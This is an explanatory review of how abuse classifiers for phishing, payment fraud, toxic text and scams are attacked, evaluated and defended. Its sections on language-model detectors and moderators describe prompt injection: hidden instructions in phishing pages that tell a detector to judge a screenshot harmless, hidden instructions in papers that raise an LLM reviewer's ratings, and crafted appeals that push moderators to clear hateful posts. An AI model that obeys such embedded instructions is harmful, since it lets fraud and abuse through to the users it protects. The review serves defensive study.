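Miao and colleagues altered 135 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the browser's image classifier. The test ran on a local server with a modified copy of the browser, so it shows that the attack works on the model, not that phishers have used it. The attack took far more expertise than blurring a logo, but the same altered page would work against everyone with that version of the model, so a criminal could spread the effort over many victims. The defence took less effort, as simple additions to the classifier caught most of the altered pages again. If those additions also run in the browser, an attacker could reverse-engineer them too.

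### Detectors built on language models

Newer detectors use a large language model to classify a page as phishing or legitimate from its address, code and screenshot. The phisher writes much of this input and can include instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection that requires neither gradients nor a copy of the model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested several ways of hiding such instructions where a model would process them but visitors would overlook them. Even the most advanced models they tried were vulnerable, both in controlled settings and on real phishing sites.

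Combining several kinds of evidence may limit the damage. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to weigh a page's text, structure and appearance alongside a memory of earlier cases. Its developers added an instruction to phishing pages to judge the screenshot harmless. In another test, on a sample of 500 addresses, they added a false statement about the page's brand to phishing pages on social networks. Many detectors compare a page's brand with its address, so a fake bank page hosted by a social network might pass if the model identified the network as the page's brand.

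According to the developers, an instruction in the screenshot can mislead one of the detector's tools but cannot easily outweigh all the other evidence. Facebook's layers rely on the same idea. But the developers tested fixed sentences against their own product, and they acknowledge that attackers can use automated search to find much stronger wording. If the detector relies on a model that anyone can rent, a phisher can also test attacks on that model in private, although not on the rest of the system.

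Phishers can also use language models to write their messages. *SoK* (2025) compares five academic and five industrial detectors on phishing text from people and from language models, without retraining the detectors on the new messages. The test can show whether a new style of writing gets past current detectors, but they might recover after retraining, as Lowd and Meek's spam filters did.

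## Payment fraud: testing classifiers with attacks that could really be carried out

A phisher can rewrite most of a web page, but someone paying with a stolen card can choose the amount and time of a payment without being able to edit the account's history or a credit agency's records. Tests that ignore this difference can make a fraud classifier look much weaker than it is, and tests that correct for it badly can make it look much safer. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests designed around this problem, cites an industry figure of $33.41 billion for the worldwide cost of card fraud in 2024.

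### Labels that arrive late or never

A payment company often learns that it let a fraudulent payment through only when the cardholder disputes the charge. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) say that reliable labels take weeks to months to arrive and that investigators have time to confirm only some cases. Both work for Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia.

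A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so the company can't be sure whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. Suppose it blocks 1,000 payments and later receives 100 disputes about payments it allowed. If 900 of the blocked payments were fraudulent, the classifier has a recall of 90% and a precision of 90%. If only 100 were, its recall is 50% and its precision 10%. The company can't tell from the disputes which case it is in. A new model trained only on completed payments would also learn about fraud mainly from the cases the old model missed.

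The company could let a random sample of suspicious payments through and see which ones are disputed, as Facebook sometimes does with suspicious accounts, but someone would have to cover the fraud losses. He and Loh rule out letting known attacks continue just to get a control group. Researchers therefore tend to replay old data or simulate attacks, and their results depend on what they allow the simulated attacker to do.

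### Three ways to test the same model

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. One concerns loans that borrowers failed to repay, which is credit risk rather than payment fraud. They included it because its fields obey strict rules and because borrowers control some of them and lenders control others.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Card payments with anonymised features |
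| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments |
| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 20% | Loans |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments |

The researchers trained a small neural network, a collection of decision trees (XGBoost, which banks commonly use), and an ensemble that averages these two with a simpler model. The main attack was gradient-based and ran against the neural network. Over ten steps, it could change each value by at most 0.1, which for a number such as the transaction amount means a tenth of a standard deviation.

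Zeng and colleagues tested this attack under three protocols. In the unconstrained protocol, the attack may change any field in any way within the limit. The filtered protocol uses the same altered records but discards the impossible ones afterwards. In the constrained protocol, the program repairs the record after every step, so the next step starts from a possible record. A stricter version of this protocol also freezes every field that the attacker could not change in reality.

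The choice of protocol can reverse a test's result, as an invented example shows. A thief pays with a stolen Visa card, the model gives the payment a score of 0.56, and the company blocks anything above 0.50. The model stores the card type as two numbers, one for Visa and one for Mastercard, which are 1 and 0 for this card. The attack finds three small changes that lower the score. Reducing the amount lowers it by 0.04, changing the card to 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard lowers it by 0.05, and giving the account a longer purchase history lowers it by 0.03.

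| Protocol | Changes that remain | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All three | 0.44 | Attack succeeds |
| Filtered | None, as the record is impossible | None | No valid attack |
| Constrained | Amount and history | 0.49 | Attack succeeds |
| Constrained, with frozen fields | Amount | 0.52 | Attack fails |

The first success is meaningless because a card's brand cannot be 90% Visa. The filter rejects the whole record because of that one impossible field, even though the other two changes would have been enough to fool the model. The third row still assumes that the thief can invent past purchases. Only the last row is limited to changes he could actually make, and the model withstands that attack.

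### How the verdicts changed

Zeng and colleagues measured the attack's damage with the PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of fraud in the data. Without constraints, the attack cut the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov.

However, hardly any of the altered records were possible. The next table gives the number of valid records on which the attack changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs. Their share of all changed decisions is in brackets.

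| Dataset | Filtered | Constrained | Constrained, with frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 (47%) | 4.3 (100%) |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 (73%) | 2,832.3 (100%) |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 (100%) | 13.0 (100%) |

CCFD is missing because its fields are anonymised, so nobody can write rules for them. It also has only about ten fraudulent payments to test, because Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing.

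On the loan data, a researcher who relied on the filter would have found about four valid attacks and might have called the model safe. The main obstacle was a formula that links the monthly instalment to the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,900, the instalment has to fall to $328.82. The unconstrained attack changes the amount and the instalment separately and almost always violates the formula that links them, while the constrained attack recalculates the instalment after each step.

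Surprisingly, freezing fields on the loan data raised the number of valid attacks. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the freeze, but without it, a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule, for example that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the lender's fields probably prevented those errors without weakening the attack much, because the model also relied on fields that borrowers fill in themselves. On IEEE-CIS, most of the useful information was in fields that the researchers had frozen, so valid attacks almost disappeared.

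These counts include every changed decision, whether the model newly accepts a fraudulent payment or newly flags an honest one, so they don't measure how often fraud succeeds. The limit of 0.1 is also unrelated to how hard a change is for a thief, who can easily cut a purchase from $900 to $20. The limit even prevents a thief from switching to a different type of card. If the original card is a Visa, the Visa value can't fall below 0.9 and the Mastercard value can't rise above 0.1, so the repair step, which picks the larger of the two, always restores Visa. A thief who can't edit an account's history may still be able to hijack an account with a better history.

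The choice of protocol also affected which model looked best. In a second attack, which needs no gradients, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC on unconstrained IEEE-CIS data (0.109) and the decision trees had the lowest (0.037). After filtering, the trees had the highest (0.548) and the network had the lowest (0.432). But filtering removed almost all the altered records, and the network scored 0.433 without any attack, so the filtered ranking seems to show little more than which model works best when nobody attacks it. Zeng and colleagues did not run this attack with the constraints built in, so it remains unclear which model a bank should prefer.

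They also compared the undefended network with three defences. Adversarial training, which adds altered records with correct labels to the training data, worked best on the three datasets with rules. Under the strictest protocol, it raised the PR-AUC on the loan data from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score without an attack. The altered records came from the same attack used in the test, so a different attack might do more damage. Input validation, which pulls in values more than three standard deviations from the average, did not help, as one would expect when the attack changes values by a tenth of a standard deviation. The ensemble did best on CCFD but scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, compared with 0.412 for the undefended network.

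### Following the money at Grab

FraudBench treats each payment separately, but organised fraudsters use thousands of accounts. He and Loh look for the places where those accounts send their money. They argue that a gang can't combine large scale, low costs and many separate ways to take money out. Scripts can create fake accounts cheaply, but each extra merchant account or bank card needs an identity check, and each accomplice has to be recruited. Profitable gangs therefore send money from many accounts to a few merchants or drivers. He and Loh cite earlier research on spam, which found that a handful of banks handled the vast majority of purchases of the advertised goods.

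Their method starts with a weak signal, such as a phone with altered security settings. Plenty of honest customers have such phones, so the signal can't justify a ban. But if 99% of a shop's customers have them, something is wrong. For a shop with t payments, of which s carry the signal, He and Loh first calculate a smoothed share,

p̃ = (s + Mp) / (t + M),

where p is the signal's share of all payments and M is the average number of payments per shop. The score is

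z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t).

Suppose 10% of all payments carry the signal and the average shop has 100 payments. A shop with two payments, both suspicious, scores only 0.08, because the smoothing discounts small samples. A shop with 1,000 payments, 990 of them suspicious, scores 85. In quiet periods at Grab no score went above about 30, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40. Analysts then review the shop or driver and the suspicious accounts linked to it before anyone is banned.

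In the first case, fake passengers used promotional codes in the second half of 2025 to pay for trips with colluding drivers. The weak signal was the use of a promotion. On one day at the peak, more than 20,000 users met this criterion, but only about 16% of them were confirmed fraudsters. At a threshold of 10, the method flagged 84 drivers and 3,650 of their passengers with 91% precision, and caught 99.5% of the reviewer-confirmed fraudsters.

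In the second case, from the first half of 2025, the gang used stolen cards to top up fake accounts and then spent the money at colluding shops. The signal was a manipulated device, which has no direct connection with card fraud. At the threshold of 40, the method flagged seven shops and 466 users, but only 81 of those users were on the police's list of confirmed fraudsters, a precision of 17%.

That list was very incomplete, covering only about a tenth of the users flagged over the whole incident. He and Loh therefore took a random sample of 20 flagged users who were not on it and looked them up about 15 months later. Grab had closed all 20 accounts, and the case notes suggested payment fraud. From this they estimate a precision of at least 87%. The sample is small, and because many of the bans came from later cases, some users may not yet have been committing fraud when they were flagged.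 But the check shows how badly late labels can distort a measurement. The method also missed 44% of the fraudsters on the police list, who lacked the signal.

### Whether evasion is expensive

He and Loh claim they can publish the method because attackers who know it have no cheap way around it. They concede that a gang could send honest customers to a colluding shop to dilute the signal, or avoid the signals Grab measures, but they expect either tactic to reduce the gang's profits.

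In the example above, the shop that scored 85 would need about 4,300 more ordinary payments to fall below 40, which is probably too many. But if the gang split its 1,000 payments equally between four such shops, each would score only about 34. Whether the three extra shops would be too expensive depends on what a colluding owner charges and how much each stolen payment brings in, and He and Loh report neither.

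The promotion case suggests that some gangs can already spread out. When the threshold rose from 10 to 40, the method stopped catching about a tenth of the known fraudsters, because those fraudsters used drivers with middling scores. He and Loh expect the argument to be weaker where criminals can cash out without an identity check, such as through lax cryptocurrency services or automated resale of digital goods.

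Neither case tested how attackers respond to the published method. The card case replayed old data. In the promotion case, the system went live on 19 December, after Grab had reduced the attack by pausing promotions. It then found up to about 300 remaining suspicious users a day. The attack never returned to its former size, but Grab was also using other rules.

The formula also contributed little to the success in these two cases. When He and Loh simply ranked shops and drivers by the number of suspicious payments, they got the same list at the highest threshold. The formula did help in a test on Amazon reviews with simulated fraud, where its precision was 92%, compared with 57% for simple counting. When the researchers made the links between fake users and products sparse enough, every method they tried failed.

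### Fraud in the "clean" training data

Some detectors avoid the need for fraud labels by learning only what normal accounts look like. They must be trained on normal accounts, but because fraud labels arrive late, the company can't be sure that all the training accounts are normal. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, measured what happens when some are not.

Their detector learns how an account's features usually relate to the average features of its neighbours. Facebook's engineers also argued that neighbours' features are harder for a fraudster to control than the account's own. The detector flags accounts that do not fit the pattern, and its threshold is set to flag 5% of a held-back sample of supposedly normal accounts. One dataset contains about 153,000 wallets on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, 0.7% of them labelled as phishing. The other contains about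 11,000 Reddit users, 3.3% of them banned.

In an attack called relation camouflage, a fraudulent account links itself to the ten legitimate accounts with the most connections, so that its neighbourhood looks more normal. On Ethereum, the detector caught 80.5% of the camouflaged accounts when its training data was clean, 68.2% when 5% of the data was fraudulent, and only 39.0% when 10% was. On Reddit, detection stayed between 63.5% and 70.0%. Fraud in the training data hardly reduced detection of three other simulated attacks on either network.

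The drop to 39.0% does not mean that ordinary reporting delays would ruin the detector. When Bayram and Cordy added each available phishing wallet once, fraud made up only 0.8% of the Ethereum training data, and detection was 85.6%, a small improvement that is probably due to chance. To reach 10%, they had to include the same fraudulent wallets many times. An attacker might reach that level by flooding the network with wallets that nobody reports, which would resemble the poisoning of Gmail's filter through false reports.

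Part of the damage may come from the threshold. The researchers also put fraud into the sample used to set it, so fraudulent wallets took up some of the 5% that the detector was supposed to flag. This raised the threshold, and the share of legitimate wallets flagged fell from 4.6% to 2.7%. A company that could estimate this effect might lower the threshold and recover some of the lost detection, but with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would help less against an attacker who keeps adding genuine connections, because such an account eventually looks just like a legitimate one, as Bayram and Cordy acknowledge.

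### Stripe's figures for card testing

Payment companies can test their classifiers against attacks by real criminals. In May 2025 Stripe, which processed $1.4 trillion in payments in 2024, announced a "foundation model" trained on tens of billions of transactions. It reported that the model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight".

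Card testers buy lists of stolen card numbers and try small payments to find out which cards still work. The fees alone can bankrupt a small shop within hours, according to Stripe's account of a wave of attacks in 2022. Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts on the worst day. It responded to the attacks by adding new limits on the number of requests and cutting the time needed to update its models from a day or two to an hour.

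The 64% is a relative increase. Detection rose from 59% to 97%, according to the introduction to an interview with Emily Sands of Stripe in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. If those figures are right, the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%, a reduction of about 93%, which is a larger improvement than the 64% suggests.

Stripe contrasts the overnight gain with the progress of its earlier models, which took two years to reduce card testing by 80%. The comparison is misleading because the 80% is a fall in the amount of card testing, while the 64% is a rise in the share of attacks detected.

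Stripe also had to decide for itself what counted as an attack, because card networks supply no labels for card testing. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes how the company uses its own labels to retrain its models quickly. The 97% doesn't account for attacks that nobody recognised. The announcement gives no false-positive rate either, so the improvement could have come from blocking more legitimate payments. In 2022, by contrast, Stripe claimed to have halved the number of successful attacks without increasing the share of legitimate payments it wrongly blocked.

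Card testing is also easier to recognise than most payment fraud. In a quarter of the testing attacks that Stripe blocks, criminals attempt more than a million transactions against one business, according to Stripe's *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report* (2025). The 97% figure can't be applied to fraud with stolen cards, because a thief who makes one purchase leaves no such pattern and, according to Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, detecting this fraud needs different models and signals.

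Above all, an overnight result leaves attackers no time to react. Given time, they could spread a million attempts over 10,000 shops, at only a hundred per shop. This would work less well against Stripe than against a single shop's filter, because Stripe can recognise the same card or device across many businesses. Merchant Risk Council's *Using AI to Combat Rising Card Testing* (2025), a description of a talk by Sony and Stripe, mentioned in September 2025, four months after the announcement, that Stripe was seeing more sophisticated and more widely distributed attacks. It does not connect them with the new model or give a new detection rate.

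## Abusive text: from the Perspective classifier to language models

Classifiers of abusive text have to learn from people's differing opinions, because no event reveals whether a comment is abusive in the way that a disputed charge shows a payment company it let a fraud through. The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. Its makers took millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy", as Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*.

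A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check what their language models wrote and to remove harmful text from training data, according to a Jigsaw manager cited in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

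### What the score means

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) says a score of 0.7 means that seven out of ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the score measures agreement among readers, or anything else in the real world. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most sites. Suppose a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance that a comment in that collection was toxic. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds of 7 to 3 would become 7 to 57, so the same score would mean a chance of only about 11%.

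The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did so without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A website that never changed its threshold could therefore have started removing different comments.

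Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling customer demand for a separate tool for this task. The company offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it.

### Two early tests

In February 2017 Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and slightly changed the spelling or punctuation of the insults. The scores fell from 0.79–0.91 to 0.02–0.20, although a reader would still understand every phrase. When they negated the phrases instead, for example with "not an idiot", the scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84. The classifier evidently reacted more to the insulting words than to the meaning of the sentence. Nine hand-picked phrases show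 that evasion is possible, but not how often it works. The page also displayed the score immediately, which a real platform need not do.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the test and found that Perspective had improved. The same changes now left the scores between 0.38 and 0.94. But when they altered the word boundaries and added one friendly word, all nine phrases scored below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective considered a comment unlikely to be toxic.

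Their main experiment covered seven academic hate-speech classifiers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a classifier with 90% precision and 10% recall scores only 0.18. The table shows the F1 score on hateful text for two of the seven classifiers, before and after the researchers retrained them on altered copies of their training data.

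| Change to the text | Character model | Retrained | Word model | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | | 0.70 | |
| Misspellings | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Missing spaces | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Added common words | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The word model looks up whole words in its vocabulary. Removing the spaces turns a comment into one long unknown word, and retraining hardly helps because the next comment becomes a different unknown word. The character model uses sequences of up to five characters, most of which stay the same without the spaces. Google's RETVec later used characters in a similar way to recognise disguised words in Gmail.

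However, part of the difference may come from the data. Both character models in the study were trained on Wikipedia comments, and all five word models were trained on tweets. The Wikipedia comments were about four times as long on average, so the same number of added words diluted them less. The results also make retraining look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers tested the models on the same kinds of change they had used to retrain them.

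The study also found errors in the other direction. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82. When a classifier trained to find personal attacks on Wikipedia was run on three collections of hateful tweets, its F1 score, averaged over hateful and ordinary text, dropped from 0.86 to between 0.24 and 0.50. People had labelled the collections with different ideas of what counted as hate, which no change to the model could fix.

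### Where language models come in

A language model can take the platform's rule as input along with the comment, so a company can change the rule without training a new classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how platforms and researchers use such models at four stages of abuse detection. Most of the results it covers come from benchmarks rather than live platforms.

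The first stage is labelling. In one project, three language models voted on how to label 48,330 examples of media bias, and classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on experts' labels. In the second stage, detection, the models classify new posts, especially those with sarcasm and veiled insults that older classifiers miss. In the third, they help human reviewers by summarising long threads and drafting explanations for users. Kath and colleagues warn that fluent explanations make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong verdict, and that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The fourth stage is auditing, in which models generate test attacks and look for groups whose posts the system treats unfairly.

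Cost limits how much abuse detection a large language model can do. A small classifier processes a comment in one pass, whereas a language model generates its answer piece by piece, and a leading model can cost hundreds of times as much per comment. As a hypothetical example, a platform receives a billion posts a day, and the small model costs $1 per million posts while the large one costs $500. Sending every post to the large model would cost $500,000 a day. If the small model checks every post and only the 2% with borderline scores go to the large one, the total is $11,000 a day.

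The drawback of this saving is that an abuser only has to fool the small model, as with Chrome's phishing filter. If the small model sends 60% of abusive posts to the large model and allows the rest, and the large model catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 57% overall. A better large model could raise that to 60% at most. The attacks of 2017 and 2018 therefore still matter, even on a platform that uses the best language model available.

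### Why a cautious model misjudges

Developers usually train chatbots with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, including ones that avoid harmful content. This makes the chatbot safer but not necessarily better at moderation, because a moderator has to tell a threat from a news report about a threat. Kath and colleagues describe models that flag harmless discussions of historical violence, medical terms or fictional weapons because they resemble dangerous ones.

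Whether a language model labels too many or too few texts as abusive depends on how it was trained. In a comparison by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, which the survey summarises, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, both trained with human feedback, labelled too many. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions on data with few abusive examples, labelled too few. Newer models may behave differently. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets, so a company could partly correct for the error by moving the threshold. But if it labels training data with a model that flags too many texts, the small classifiers trained on that data will also flag too many.

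Perspective may have passed some of its errors on to language models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate the models' answers or the prompts used to test them. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Developers who filter training data with such a tool remove harmless sentences about gay people, and they will not notice the loss if they evaluate the finished model with the same tool.

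### Disguised text in the laboratory

Abusers can disguise a word in more ways in Chinese than in English, because they can split a character into its components or replace parts of it with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on such text. They compared 980 texts with disguised versions of each, some as text and some as images. In a separate check, two people identified 99% of the altered characters without any context.

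Across 176,916 comparisons, disguising texts raised the models' miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate on other texts by 4.7 points. Disguising the words that made a text harmful hurt performance more than disguising the words around them. The models also had to write out each text as they read it and state its meaning, which revealed mistakes in reading, interpretation and the final judgement.

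The models' verdicts changed more than their average accuracy suggests. The models kept only about 76% of their correct decisions, yet accuracy over four categories fell by just 5.0 points. A model that at first judged 60 of 100 texts correctly would lose about 15 of those and gain about 10 others. An abuser who can post several disguised versions of a text can exploit these changes even if average accuracy hardly moves. Wang and colleagues did not select the disguises that worked best against each model, as such an abuser would. Their labels are also debatable, since the two people who checked each text often disagreed before settling on a common answer.

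Small classifiers often misjudge disguised text even after training on the same kinds of disguise. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that HateBERT, a small model first built for abusive English, misjudged 27% of Korean texts with pronunciation-based changes and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emojis. A model first built for Korean might have done better.

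Coded language hides abuse in euphemisms or hints without altering any characters. In a 2025 study summarised by Kath and colleagues, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand found that a language model could label the same veiled insult harmful or neutral depending on the wording of the prompt. The models also missed euphemisms and flagged harmless sentences that mentioned sensitive groups.

### Instructions hidden in the content

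Like language-model phishing detectors, a moderator model may be open to prompt injection, because it receives the platform's instructions and the user's post as a single text. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that hidden instructions in uploaded documents could distort the summaries that popular services produced. Peer review is closer to moderation than summarising is, because the writer wants a lenient verdict. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which hidden instructions in scientific papers led a language model to give higher ratings.

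Neither experiment measured the error rate on ordinary posts. An attacker can do less with a moderator that can answer only "allow" or "remove" than with an assistant that can send emails, but a spammer still succeeds if the moderator answers "allow".

Appeals create another opening for abuse. Kath and colleagues describe chatbots that would summarise a user's objection for a human reviewer. If the chatbot can also change the verdict, users have a reason to find out which objections it accepts. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) examines this using objections in the style of a human annotator, meant to make a language model clear hateful posts or condemn harmless ones.

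### What live use looks like

There is much less public evidence from live platforms. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, someone who appears to work for Discourse writes that customers now use a language-model feature instead of Perspective. One user replies that an older Gemini model was not good enough for his community, but neither of them gives an error rate.

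In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured AutoMod, a live system that the streaming site Twitch offers to people who run channels. AutoMod uses machine learning, but the researchers do not identify it as a language model. To avoid exposing anyone to hate speech, they sent messages from existing datasets to their own closed channels in December 2024 and January 2025.

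At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages, and 6.8% in two datasets of hate without explicit slurs. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it removed every one of those messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. A large platform's filter still relied heavily on individual words eight years after Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective.

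The 22% figure does not reflect all of Twitch's defences. Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and Twitch banned the researchers' bots so often that they needed 30 developer accounts. A real abuser would face the same obstacles, which a test of the text classifier alone would not measure.

### Machine-written posts as camouflage

Misspellings and strange symbols can reveal an abuser. Language models make it easy to write fluent, ordinary-looking posts instead, which can help an account pass as genuine. *ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) tested such posts against classifiers that judge a user by up to 20 recent posts. The simulated attacker added one new post to the end of the list, written by either PETGEN, a program built to fool such classifiers, or LLaMA, a general language model from Meta.

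One dataset contained 794 Wikipedia editors, half of them vandals. The table gives F1 scores for finding the vandals. HRNN is a neural network that processes the posts in order, and TIES is based on a system that Facebook uses. ROBAD is the researchers' own model. Its training included simulated attacks, as did the fine-tuned model's.

| Classifier | No attack | PETGEN | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
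| HRNN | 0.658 | 0.605 | 0.628 |
| TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.631 |
| ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.697 |

The general model did more damage to TIES than the purpose-built program did, so an attacker may not need special software. ROBAD's score barely changed, but without its training on simulated attacks, the score fell to 0.619 when LLaMA wrote the post.

The results for Yelp reviewers contradict He et al.'s claim that ROBAD lost the least under every attack. Posts generated by LLaMA lowered ROBAD's score from 0.708 to 0.682 and the fine-tuned model's only from 0.656 to 0.652, although ROBAD still scored higher. Yelp's filter produced the labels, so the test measures agreement with another classifier, including its mistakes.

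Half the editors in the Wikipedia data were vandals, so a program that flagged everyone would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.667. HRNN and TIES had slightly lower F1 scores than that even before anyone attacked them. ROBAD did slightly better, with a recall of 82% and a precision of 61.5%, which implies that it flagged about half of the honest editors. If only one editor in 100 were a vandal, fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be vandals. ROBAD resisted the added posts well, but it flags too many honest editors for a platform to ban people based on its predictions.

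## How companies attack their own classifiers: simulated scammers and public contests

ROBAD's developers chose their test attack in advance, but a real vandal who failed with one extra post could try something else. Before releasing a classifier, a company wants to know how well it will work once attackers have had time to respond.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest way to test a new model is to replay old traffic through it. Engineers can also run it beside the current model without acting on its decisions, release it to a small share of users, or have people attack it.

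| Test | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Performance on known abuse, once labels have arrived | Any reaction to the new model |
| Silent run | Performance on today's traffic | Any reaction, because the model blocks nothing |
| Small release | Bugs, complaints and effects on honest users | Reactions that pay only after full release |
| Deliberate attack | Weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet | Tricks the testers don't think of, and whether a trick would pay |

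The spammer in the earlier example would hardly notice a small release, even though it looks realistic. If the platform gives 1% of users a new classifier with 99% recall instead of 90%, his average profit falls from 3 cents per attempt to about 2.96 cents. He would lose money and have a good reason to change his methods only after a full release. The services in Instagram's experiment did react to a block on a tenth of accounts, but their software checked for blocks automatically.

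In red teaming, an independent team tries to break into a system by any means it can. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for estimating how likely an attack is, and credits Facebook with the first AI red team in industry. A red team can still misjudge the danger because its members, unlike spammers, have inside knowledge and salaries that don't depend on an attack's thin profit margins.

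### Simulated scammers

A red team can try only a limited number of ideas, so Facebook automated part of the work. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a scaled-down simulation of Facebook in which bots control test accounts. A friend request between bots runs the same server code as a real one, on a system of several hundred million lines of code. The bots call the company's internal software directly rather than going through the website or apps, so WW can't show whether a scammer would get past a warning screen.

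Facebook has to keep the bots away from real people. Bots that only read data can observe the real network without changing it. The company generates large artificial networks for bots that send messages or make friends. It also has to keep the bots' activity out of its business statistics and prevent them from overloading the real service.

The scammer bots learn through reinforcement learning. Each bot takes an action, observes the result and uses the reward it receives to choose its next action. The reward depends on how well the bot finds suitable targets. The targets are also bots, but they follow fixed rules meant to imitate likely victims.

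A layer between the bots and the platform controls what the bots can do and see. Engineers can use it to try a new message limit, for example, without rewriting Facebook's code. A program can also search for settings that hinder the scammers but have little effect on ordinary users.

In an invented example, a scammer bot finds a target with 2% of its random friend requests and 6% of its requests to members of hobby groups, so it learns to use the groups. Engineers then hide the membership lists from new accounts, which cuts the success rate of group requests to 1%. If the engineers replayed the bot's old requests, they would estimate that the scammer now succeeds 1% of the time. A better estimate is 2%, because a bot that keeps learning would go back to random requests.

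Hiding the lists also works without a classifier that recognises scammers. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that a platform can sometimes prevent abuse it can't detect.

### What Facebook published about the results

Besides simulating scams, Facebook was using, or planned to use, WW bots to post forbidden content without detection, search for such content, collect other bots' data and break privacy rules. The privacy test is the easiest to automate. If a code change lets a bot read another bot's messages for the first time, engineers know that something may have gone wrong.

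Ahlgren and colleagues examined Facebook's most damaging software bugs and found that up to 25% arose from interactions between users. Automatic checks were suitable for at least a tenth of these, or roughly 2.5% of the total. That is useful at a company that made more than 100,000 code changes a week, but the finding concerns faulty software, not fraud.

They give no figure for WW's effect on scams and withhold sensitive details of how Facebook hinders scammers. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a later paper on WW, describes the system as deployed but treats measurement as a research challenge, including how to check that WW's results are valid. The programme for ICSE's *DeepTest 2021* lists a talk on testing WW itself. One of the methods is metamorphic testing, which checks whether results change as expected when the correct result is unknown. For instance, a stricter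 limit on messages should not increase the number that bots send.

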